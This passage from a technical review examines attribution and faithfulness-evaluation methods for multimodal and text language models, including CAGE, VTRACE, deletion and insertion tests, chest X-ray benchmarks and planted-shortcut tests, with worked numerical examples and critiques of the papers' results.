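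Using the log-probability of the whole response as the target score partly solves this, because that score includes the first "40". To explain only the final answer, we have to work out which earlier tokens it depended on and what those tokens depended on.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for text with a method called CAGE. They first use an ordinary attribution method to score the influence of every earlier token on each generated token. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attribution that goes to token $j$. The total influence along all paths is

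$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because a token can only be influenced by earlier ones.

For example, suppose an answer gets 20% of its attribution from the first sentence of the prompt and 80% from a sentence the model wrote earlier. The model's sentence gets 25% of its own attribution from the first prompt sentence and 75% from the second. The first prompt sentence then has a total influence of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, and the second has $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. If we counted only direct influence, the second prompt sentence would get 0.

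Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. With integrated gradients, CAGE raised coverage from 0.55 to 0.64 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 but lowered it slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, in the 8-billion-parameter version. The gains were larger when the scores came from deleting sentences, with coverage rising from 0.24 to 0.42 in the smaller model. CAGE also did better than direct attribution in all the reported deletion tests, though sometimes only by a tiny amount.

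The coverage test assumes that a model uses every relevant sentence about equally, and clipping the negative scores discards evidence against an answer. In multimodal models, each row of $A$ also compares signal tokens with text tokens, so if the underlying method scores one modality too low, the graph carries that error into every later step.

### How VTRACE follows the paths

Yuan and colleagues address both reasoning paths and differences between modalities with VTRACE, a method for vision-language models. In one of their examples, a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture. VTRACE ranks seven image patches among its top ten tokens, while two existing methods rank none in their top ten, which include option letters and punctuation.

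VTRACE uses the model's internal vectors instead of gradients. In each layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to the vector at position $j$, made up of contributions from earlier positions. VTRACE measures how far the contribution from token $i$ points in the same direction as the update:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \big\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \big\rangle\right]_+}{\big\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \big\rVert_2}.$$

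Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention from position $j$ to token $i$ in head $h$, and $\tilde f_i$ is token $i$'s contribution through that head minus the average contribution for its modality. Subtracting the average removes whatever all image tokens, or all prompt tokens, have in common. The brackets with a plus sign set negative totals to zero.

After dividing $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, VTRACE adds up the direct and indirect paths:

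$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \gamma^\tau\, \widehat W^\tau = (I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Yuan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$, which makes this the same path sum as in CAGE. The difference is that CAGE makes each generated token's incoming influence add up to 1, while in VTRACE the total can grow with the number of paths.

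Each token $r$ then gets the score $u_r = (1 + \text{In}_r)\,\text{Out}_r$, where $\text{Out}_r$ is its total influence on the output being explained and $\text{In}_r$ is the total influence reaching it from earlier tokens. The score therefore counts both paths that start at the token and paths that pass through it.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of a police officer, where the decisive patch shows the officer's cap. This patch ranks 164th of 176 by direct attribution and 51st when they follow only the strongest path. It ranks 2nd when they add up all the paths, because evidence from the cap reaches the answer through several words in the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge".

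Suppose the cap has a direct weight of 0.01 to the answer. It also has a weight of 0.3 to each of four reasoning words, and each of those words has a weight of 0.2 to the answer. The strongest path contributes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, but all the paths together contribute $0.01 + 4 \times 0.06 = 0.25$. A patch with a single path of 0.1 would rank above the cap if we counted only the strongest path, but below it if we summed all the paths.

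The image's share of the attribution for the answer also rises as longer paths are included. It is 0.7% for direct influence alone, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Much of the apparent neglect of images can therefore come from leaving out the influence they have through the intermediate reasoning.

### Calibrating images against text

To put the scores for image and text tokens on one scale, VTRACE measures how much the response depends on each modality. It replaces the image tokens, the prompt's text tokens or both with padding and records the drop in the log-probability of the fixed response. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are these drops, the Shapley values of the two modalities are

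$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac12\,(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I).$$

Suppose removing the image lowers the log-probability by 2, removing the text lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 6. If the text is already gone, removing the image lowers it by only $6 - 5 = 1$, so the image's average is 1.5. If the image is already gone, removing the text lowers it by $6 - 2 = 4$, so the text's average is 4.5. The two averages add up to 6, and the image's share is 25%.

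VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by a single factor so that they make up this share of the overall total. If the image scores add up to 2 and the text scores to 18, a factor of 3 raises the image total to 6 out of 24. A patch with a score of 0.5 rises to 1.5 and now ranks above a word with a score of 1.2. The ranking among the patches stays the same. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores unchanged.

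This calibration comes from masking and takes three extra forward passes, but it could also be applied to gradient energy. If a change of units divided all the image energies by a billion, the calibration factor would be a billion times larger and the final scores would be the same. The scores would still depend on the padding, which also removes the question and so increases the text's share, as in Jiang and colleagues' study.

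Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, using Qwen3-VL-8B. In the joint test, they removed (deletion) or restored (insertion) image and text tokens together, in order of their scores, and measured the effect on the response's probability. The table gives averages over the six sets. Higher is better for insertion, and lower for deletion.

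| Method | What it uses | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| HETA | Second derivatives, masking and attention | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through a network of attention weights | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | Attention multiplied across layers | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| IFR | Contributions traced through each layer | 0.54 | 0.25 |
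| AttnLRP | Relevance passed backwards | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FlashTrace | A limited number of reasoning steps | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| VTRACE | All paths, with calibration | 0.61 | 0.18 |

VTRACE improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0% over the best other method on each set. When the researchers removed only image tokens, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. Results on other models were similar, with a few exceptions. For example, attention rollout did slightly better on image insertion for one set of puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B.

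Most of VTRACE's advantage comes from adding up the paths. In a test of its components, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without indirect paths, but only to 0.602 without calibration. The calibration may have an advantage in this test, because it uses the effect of removing tokens and the test measures the same kind of effect. None of the seven methods was a plain gradient norm, so the comparison does not show how well gradient energy would do.

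VTRACE can miss image regions that influence the answer but don't appear clearly in the written reasoning. In a question about the ball closest to a snooker player, some of its top patches were on the dark background above the table. Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE's map with the effect of blurring each patch in four test pictures. VTRACE matched that effect best in two pictures, tied with FlowTracer in the third and did worse than AttnLRP in the fourth.

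### Shapley shares for whole modalities

Other studies use Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. *MM-SHAP* (2022) introduced this approach for models that combine images and text. It assigns Shapley values to parts of the input, then compares the totals for each modality. On VALSE, a set of tests for linguistic details, the average share for text was 62.4% in a version of ALBEF trained to answer questions and 56.0% in a version trained to find described objects. The measure doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly, so it can be used even on tasks the model fails completely.

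*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) adapts this to audio. If $\phi_{j,t}$ is the Shapley value of input part $j$ for output token $t$, the audio share is

$$\text{A-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{j \in \text{audio}} |\phi_{j,t}|}{\sum_t \sum_{j \in \text{audio}} |\phi_{j,t}| + \sum_t \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_{j,t}|}.$$

As in Jiang and colleagues' totals, the absolute values keep positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose a score is a sum of effects, with four audio segments contributing 1, −1, 1 and −1 and the text contributing 2. The audio's share is 4 out of 6, or 67%, although removing all the audio would leave the score unchanged. VTRACE's calibration treats each modality as one unit, so it would give the audio a share of zero. Both shares can be useful, since the first measures the size of the segments' individual effects and the second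 measures their combined effect.

Studies also differ in which text they count. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which compares sound and video in speech recognition, leaves out prompt and special tokens. The instruction to transcribe therefore can't reduce the share attributed to sound or video.

Under A-SHAP, a perfectly balanced model would have a share of 0.5, but there is no reason to expect or require this for every question. A question about the instrument in a recording should depend heavily on the sound. Results from a related problem also suggest that forcing an equal split is a bad idea. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces a vision-language model's outputs to examples in its training data. Giving image and text tokens equal total weight in part of the calculation consistently made the attributions worse.

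### Where audio information reaches the text

Causal tracing measures where information from one modality enters positions that belong to another. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, ran models on a recording and then on silence of the same length. In a third run, they again used silence but copied some of the internal vectors at text positions from the first run. They measured the recovery rate,

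$$\text{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{recording}} - P_{\text{silence}}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. If the probability is 0.9 with the recording, 0.1 with silence and 0.7 after copying, the recovery rate is 0.75. They left out examples that a model answered incorrectly with the recording or correctly with silence.

The questions were about the animal, emotion, speaker's gender or language in a recording, and each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is". In every model, copying the vector at the last position restored the most probability. This is partly inevitable because the model computes its prediction from that position. Copying the vector after the final layer would restore the answer completely. The earliest layer at which copying text vectors begins to work is more informative.

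When the researchers copied the vectors at all text positions in one layer, the effect depended on the model. In two Qwen audio models, copying had almost no effect until the last third of the layers. In the two DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, it peaked earlier for emotion and gender. In some cases, copying the vectors for the answer options, such as "male, female", also helped at intermediate layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that these words prompt the model to retrieve the matching information from the audio.

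These results make it harder to divide credit between audio and text, even when gradients are taken at the input. Text tokens contain no audio information at that point, but a word may still have a large gradient because it determines what information the model extracts from the audio.

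## Tests by removing or editing parts of the input

Replacing a whole recording with silence shows whether an answer depends on the sound. To test an attribution map, researchers remove smaller pieces in order of their scores and check whether removing the high-scoring pieces changes the answer most. These tests measure dependence directly, so they are the usual way to judge whether a map is faithful. But removing part of a signal also creates a new and often strange signal, so the results are harder to interpret than they look.

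### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts with the full input and removes its parts in order of score, highest first, recording the probability of the fixed answer after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the parts in the same order. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. A good map gives a small area in the deletion test, because the probability falls early, and a large area in the insertion test, because it rises early.

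Suppose a picture has four patches, and the answer has a probability of 0.1 when all of them are hidden. Revealing patch 1 adds 0.6 to that probability, revealing patch 2 adds 0.2, and revealing patches 3 and 4 adds nothing. A good attribution map ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, and a poor one ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4.

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
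| Good map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Good map, insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Poor map, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Poor map, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The two areas for each map add up to 1 because the patches act independently, so the second test adds no information. The tests can disagree when evidence is redundant. Suppose patches 1 and 2 both show the answer, and either one alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 then have the same insertion area, 0.8, because both insert patch 1 first. Their deletion areas are 0.4 and 0.6, because the second ranking removes patch 2 later.

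Deleting $k$ of $n$ parts at random leaves a random set of $n-k$ parts, the same kind of set that results from inserting $n-k$ parts at random. If both tests use the same replacement for missing parts, the average deletion curve for random rankings is therefore the average insertion curve reversed, and the two areas are equal. A map that carries no information should then have an insertion area minus deletion area of about zero. In the first example, the difference is 0.5 for the good map and −0.1 for the poor one.

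### When the mask does the damage

A picture with black squares may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence falls, we can't tell whether the missing evidence or the squares themselves caused the drop.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%, using four kinds of replacement. The first two were black and white patches, with values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The third was the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and stops the transformer from using the removed patches.

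The table gives deletion areas for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient attention rollout is a form of gradient-weighted attention. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients element by element instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Replacement | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
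| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as any map. Its area of 0.355 is close to 0.33, the confidence of a model that assigns equal probability to all three classes, so a few black patches anywhere seem to have been enough to disrupt the classifier. With attention masking, confidence fell much more slowly under random deletion, and the better maps were clearly distinguishable from a random order.

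Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed input, but their figures support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout change places, though their confidence intervals overlap under every replacement, and HiResCAM always comes last among the six class-specific variants. The replacement has a larger effect on whether the test can distinguish a map from chance than on how the methods rank.

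The ranking of methods also depended on the test. Gradient attention rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of deletions but slightly worse at insertion. The choice of target class had a larger effect. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps for all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result. A simple map of last-layer attention, which has no target class, scored 0.407. Comparing a class-specific map with a general one therefore partly tests the effect of choosing a target class.

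The study has some weaknesses. Its classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the paper gives two different deletion areas for the GMAR method under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another.

### Retraining, infilling and better masks

One reply to the objection is to remove the top-ranked parts from all the training data and train a new model. The new model has seen the gaps in training, so a drop in accuracy must come from lost information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues did this in a benchmark and found that several attribution methods performed about the same as random rankings.

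Retraining requires a great deal of computation. Testing eleven methods at ten levels of removal would take 110 training runs, which is infeasible for a large multimodal model. Retraining also changes what the test measures. If a recording contains a city's name twice and the original model uses only the first mention, a model retrained without that mention can learn to use the second. Its accuracy stays high even though the map correctly showed what the original model used. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer. If a map always outlines the digit in a picture, removing the marked area leaves a hole that still shows which digit it was.

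Another approach is to fill the gap with realistic content, such as healthy tissue in place of a tumour. This keeps the original model but requires an editing program that works well on that type of input. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, report that chest X-rays are the only medical images for which both expert markings and a suitable public editor exist. The result also depends on the edit, which may leave traces of the original content or add evidence for another answer.

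Masks can also keep the input within the range the model can handle. Attention masking does this for transformers but requires access to the model's internals. In a multimodal model, it also matters where we apply the mask. If we hide a patch's token only from the language model, some of the patch's information still gets through, because the encoder has already spread it to other tokens. Other methods, such as ROAD, choose replacement pixels that look more natural, but the test removes less information when the replacement is closer to the original.

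### Frequency bands in machine sounds

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, removed bands of frequencies instead of patches. Their model detects faults in 14 types of machine using an anomaly score, which measures how far a sound recording is from normal ones. They divided each recording's spectrogram into five 1,600-hertz bands, set one band at a time to zero, and measured the change in the score. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the average attribution in each band.

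Occlusion, which masks small patches in turn, had an overall correlation of 0.884. Grad-CAM scored 0.536, integrated gradients 0.530 and SmoothGrad, the closest to a plain gradient, 0.400. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion has an advantage because the test also works by masking. The results varied widely between machines. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.922 for a toy car and −0.253 for a toy train, and integrated gradients beat occlusion for a grinder (0.949 against 0.827).

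The researchers note that all four methods focused on low and middle frequencies, which usually have the most energy. A map of loudness alone might therefore score well, but they did not include one for comparison. Some of the p-values are also hard to believe. For the bandsaw, a correlation of 0.090 is listed as highly significant, while one of 0.640 is not.

In another experiment, they retrained the detector with one band removed at a time. They used the AUC, which is 50% for guessing, to measure how well it separated faulty from normal sounds. On one group of machines, removing the lowest band reduced the AUC from 73.5% to 63.0%, while removing the highest raised it to 76.8%. The rise illustrates the problem with retraining. The original detector may respond to high frequencies, and a faithful map would then mark them, even though a new detector works better without them. The paper's overview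 describes retraining as part of the comparison with the attribution maps, but the detailed procedure mentions only masking.

### Chest X-rays with verified evidence

Xiong and colleagues used realistic editing to build MedGround-Bench, a test whose known answers are better supported than answers based on expert markings alone. They started with 6,170 questions from three sets of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around findings. Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" and concerns one of the marked findings, so the correct answer is always yes.

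They put the questions to six vision-language models: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and the medical model MedGemma. For each model, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

- The model answered yes.
- Its answer changed to no when an editing program, RadEdit, removed the finding from the marked region.
- Its answer stayed yes after two separate edits to everything outside the region, one to remove the finding and one to remove any abnormality.

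They did this once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning, which left 1,880 and 2,060 samples, or 3,940 in total. The same question can appear several times because the checks were specific to each model. In direct mode, about 5% of question-model pairs passed, ranging from 1.4% for the smaller Qwen model on one dataset to 19.9% for MedGemma on another.

This filtering addresses much of Jacovi and Goldberg's concern about human labels. Changing the contents of each remaining box changed the model's answer, so the boxes no longer show only where a doctor would look. But the model may not have used the whole box. If it recognises pneumonia from one corner of a marked lung, a faithful map would highlight only that corner and cover little of the region counted as correct.

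The researchers tested their own method, MedFocus, and eleven existing methods, none of which was a plain gradient norm. The main measure is overlap, which is the area shared by the method's boxes and the experts' boxes, divided by the area covered by either. Precision is the share of the method's area that falls inside the experts' boxes. The table gives percentages for direct answers, averaged over the models.

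| Method | ImaGenome, overlap | Precision | VinDR-CXR, overlap | Precision | PadChest-GR, overlap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

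Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably finds the evidence. Gradient-weighted attention seems to be the best of the earlier methods on two of the three datasets when judged by overlap alone.

### What marking everything would score

Gradient-weighted attention probably got these scores by marking all or nearly all of each image. Its recall, the share of the experts' area that it covered, was 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two datasets. The findings in VinDR-CXR are often small and can be in many parts of the chest, yet the method covered them fully in all 433 samples, which is hard to explain otherwise. When a method covers all of the experts' boxes, its overlap equals its precision, so the recall also explains why those two columns match.

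The paper describes these maps only as overly broad, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, 39.2, 7.7 and 22.7 are both the scores for marking the whole image and the average percentages of the image that the experts' boxes cover. None of the other ten existing methods beats marking the whole image on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes are small, several do, including occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

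The overlap scores look different for large and small boxes because of how the researchers turned maps into boxes. They kept the top 10% of each map's nonzero values, found the connected areas, discarded very small ones and drew a rectangle around each of the rest, up to ten per image. A thin line of bright pixels between opposite corners of an image would therefore become a box around the whole image.

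A scattered map has the opposite problem. Suppose the experts' box covers 39% of the image and a map's top 10% of pixels all fall inside it. If the rectangles add no area, the overlap is $10/39$, or 26%. This is lower than the 39% scored by a map that marks the whole image, even though the scattered map marks nothing outside the box. Integrated gradients often give scattered maps, and their recall on ImaGenome was only 13.5%.

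To check whether the fixed threshold was unfair, the researchers used 144 other questions to choose a separate threshold for each method and model. Across all three datasets, this raised the overlap from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Marking everything, which gives no information, would score about the same (26.3%) on the same samples. Choosing thresholds to maximise overlap evidently favours marking large areas.

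Precision is a fairer measure of the original maps. Randomly chosen pixels would have a precision equal to the share of the image inside the experts' boxes, which is again about 39, 8 and 23. Integrated gradients beat chance on every dataset, with 46, 15 and 34, and occlusion did better still, with 60, 22 and 44. Some of these gains could come from marking the middle of the image more often, since the lungs are usually there and the corners are usually empty. A fixed map that always marked the centre would be a useful comparison.

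The maps also varied between models. In an extra test on Lingshu-7B, another medical model, Grad-CAM's recall on ImaGenome was 11%, compared with 81% in the main results. Its precision on VinDR-CXR was 37%, compared with 12%, although only 41 questions from that dataset passed the checks for Lingshu-7B.

Explaining whole chains of reasoning was harder. When the target was the probability of the full response, the overlap for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 30.5% to 23.7% on ImaGenome. This is consistent with the earlier argument that the map for a whole response can mostly reflect tokens other than the answer, but the reasoning test also used different samples.

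### Why MedFocus has an advantage

MedFocus locates 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a labelled image of a healthy chest. It then covers each part with a black rectangle, and also covers four pairs, such as both lungs together. For each part or pair, it adds up the resulting drops in log-probability over the tokens of the fixed answer. The one with the largest total drop becomes the attribution. If no rectangle reduces the probability of the answer by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole image.

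This gives MedFocus two advantages in the benchmark. It searches for regions whose removal affects the answer, which is close to the rule for choosing the questions, and the regions it marks have about the right shape. The 11 parts come from ImaGenome, where 767 of the 804 samples have markings that include the lungs. MedFocus chose each lung in roughly three quarters of the ImaGenome samples. Always marking both lungs might score well there, but the researchers did not report such a baseline. On VinDR-CXR, where this kind of prior knowledge should help less, MedFocus's overlap was only slightly higher than occlusion's (14.9% against 13.6%), and its precision was lower.

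Occlusion was also at a disadvantage because it covered squares of only 8 by 8 pixels in 224-by-224 images. Covering such a small part of a cloudy lung may barely change the model's output, since the rest of the lung still shows the problem.

MedFocus worked better when parts of the image were covered with black rectangles than when they were replaced with realistic healthy tissue, with an average overlap of 37.9% versus 32.3%. To check that the rectangles weren't just confusing the models, the researchers also covered an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen part covered and 0.57 with the other area covered, so the location clearly mattered. But the paper doesn't give the probability with nothing covered, so we can't tell how much a rectangle lowers it regardless of position. Comparing equal areas like this takes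 little extra computation and would improve any removal test.

### Searching for the best order of removal

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares its masking method, EAGLE, with two gradient-based methods on natural images. LLaVA-CAM adapts a smoothed version of Grad-CAM to token probabilities, and iGOS++ uses gradients to optimise a mask.

EAGLE divides the picture into about 64 regions that follow its colours and edges. It then builds a ranking one region at a time, always adding the region that most improves

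$$F(S) = p(S) + \big[1 - p(V \setminus S)\big],$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is the set chosen so far, and $p$ is the probability of the chosen output token when only those regions are visible. For several tokens, EAGLE adds up their values. The first term is high if the chosen regions are sufficient for the output, and the second is high if the output needs them.

$p(S)$ traces the insertion curve along the ranking, and $p(V \setminus S)$ traces the deletion curve. EAGLE therefore searches for the ranking that does best on the tests used to evaluate it. VTRACE's calibration has a milder form of the same advantage. The effect is visible when EAGLE uses only one term of its formula, since each term mainly improves the score it corresponds to. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the first term alone gives an insertion score of 0.698 and a deletion score of 0.525, while the second alone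 gives 0.618 and 0.461.

The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for image captions, calculated from the paper's results. A random ranking has an expected difference of zero.

| Model | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

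LLaVA-CAM did no better than we would expect from a random ranking, and iGOS++ did only slightly better. EAGLE's results are best treated as an estimate of what a good ranking can achieve. The large gap shows that removing some image regions matters and that the gradient-based methods mostly failed to rank those regions first. On questions about images, the gaps were smaller for all three methods, probably because the text and the model's general knowledge determine more of each answer.

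A test of location gives more independent evidence because EAGLE doesn't optimise for it. The researchers made maps for individual object words in the captions and checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the point fell inside the box in 78% of cases with EAGLE, 67% with iGOS++ and 22% with LLaVA-CAM, so iGOS++ often found the right object despite its weak removal scores. However, this test measures plausibility, because the model may not have relied on the object itself.

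Chen and colleagues also tried to correct wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object was present. If a model wrongly said yes, they used "No" as the target and removed regions that worked against that answer until the model changed its response. EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best baseline when it could remove at most 10% of the regions. This test uses the model's answers, which are easier to interpret than an area under a curve. However, hiding part of a picture may make "No" more likely for reasons unrelated to the original mistake, so it would help to compare the results with removing equally large regions at random.

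Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 evaluations. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE took 436 seconds per picture, compared with 22 for LLaVA-CAM and 63 for iGOS++. It used 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 47 for LLaVA-CAM and 97 for iGOS++, because it stores no values for a backward pass.

### Removal scores for speech

*Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with a method called LEAF-X in speech recognition. LEAF-X combines attention weights across layers, giving more weight to attention heads that focus on a few moments. It also multiplies attention by its gradient and favours layers whose removal most reduces the probability of the word. The table shows results for Whisper-large-v3 on read speech. It also includes LIME and SpecMask, a method that masks stretches of the recording.

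| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap with word timings | Stability under small changes | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| SpecMask | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The results for Canary-Qwen on recorded talks were similar, with deletion scores of 0.68 for integrated gradients and 0.48 for LEAF-X. Ranjan and colleagues describe their metrics as proxies for faithfulness that do not prove a full causal explanation.

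The deletion score's stated direction conflicts with its full name, "deletion area over the perturbation curve". According to the paper, lower values mean a faster loss of confidence, but the area *over* a curve grows when the curve falls faster. In the four-patch example, the area between the starting probability of 0.9 and the deletion curve is 0.65 for the good map and 0.35 for the poor one. The usual version of this measure averages the drops in the score, so higher is better, and larger drops also count as better in the paper's own formula for faithfulness.

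The researchers may have reported the area *under* the curve, or reversed the scale when they normalised the scores. If the numbers really are areas over the curve, LEAF-X would have the worst deletion score and LIME the best. The paper's definitions don't make clear which is correct, so the deletion scores are weak evidence for either method.

Infidelity is supposed to measure how well a map predicts the effect of random changes to the input. For very small changes, the plain gradient should do this almost perfectly, but the paper doesn't test the plain gradient. The paper also defines every map as positive shares that add up to 1, which removes the sign and scale needed to predict a change in log-probability. A gradient map could therefore describe the model's response correctly and still get a poor infidelity score.

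## Finding shortcuts, steering and training with attributions

We can also test an attribution by acting on it. If changing a model based on high-scoring tokens works better than changing it based on random ones, the scores must contain information about the model. Researchers have used attributions to find faulty cues, steer a model's answers and train the model, and each use needs the scores to be right in a different way.

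### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct answer in the training data but not in general, such as a watermark that happens to appear on pictures of horses. Attribution could help developers find shortcuts, but this is hard to test because normally nobody knows which ones a model has learned. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers at Google solved this problem by planting known shortcuts in the training data.

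Researchers inserted nonsense words into part of the training data for text classifiers. In one version, the order of two words determined the label, so a film review with "zeroa" before "onea" was negative and one with the reverse order was positive, regardless of the rest of the text. They also put single nonsense words into other reviews without changing the labels, so that neither word was informative alone. In a simpler version, a single word determined the label. In another, a word determined the label only when a second word was present.

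The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, all of these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. There is therefore better evidence for treating the planted words as the known answer than for treating human labels that way.

The score is precision, the fraction of the k top-ranked tokens that are planted words, where k is the number of planted words. The table gives averages over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, calculated from the paper's main results. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table uses the best setting for each model.

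| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Signed mean of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Gradient energy at the token vectors would have the same precision as the gradient norm, because squaring doesn't change the ranking. The norm was almost perfect on BERT but much worse on the LSTM, where it usually found only one word of a pair. In a set of Wikipedia comments, finding both words of the ordered pair required looking through the top 13 tokens on average for the LSTM and the top two for BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Multimodal language models also have residual connections, which is encouraging, but these results come from one training run per model.

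Integrated gradients on BERT with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, even with 1,000 steps. Normalisation may explain this. If the network first scales every token vector to a standard length, shrinking the vectors towards zero has no effect until the very end of the path. The gradients along the path then differ only by a factor that is the same for every token, so averaging them can't change the ranking. A baseline of mask tokens also changes the direction of the vectors, and it raised the average precision from 0.44 to 0.65.

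A map can have high precision and still be wrong about the other tokens. Suppose two planted words have 15% of the gradient energy each and 35 other tokens have 2% each. Precision is perfect, although 70% of the energy is on words that don't matter. High precision is therefore compatible with the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found in images.

The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because it scores only models that use the shortcut. Inserting the same words into texts given to the models trained on the original data would show whether the gradient highlights them for those models too.

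### Shortcuts in images and sound

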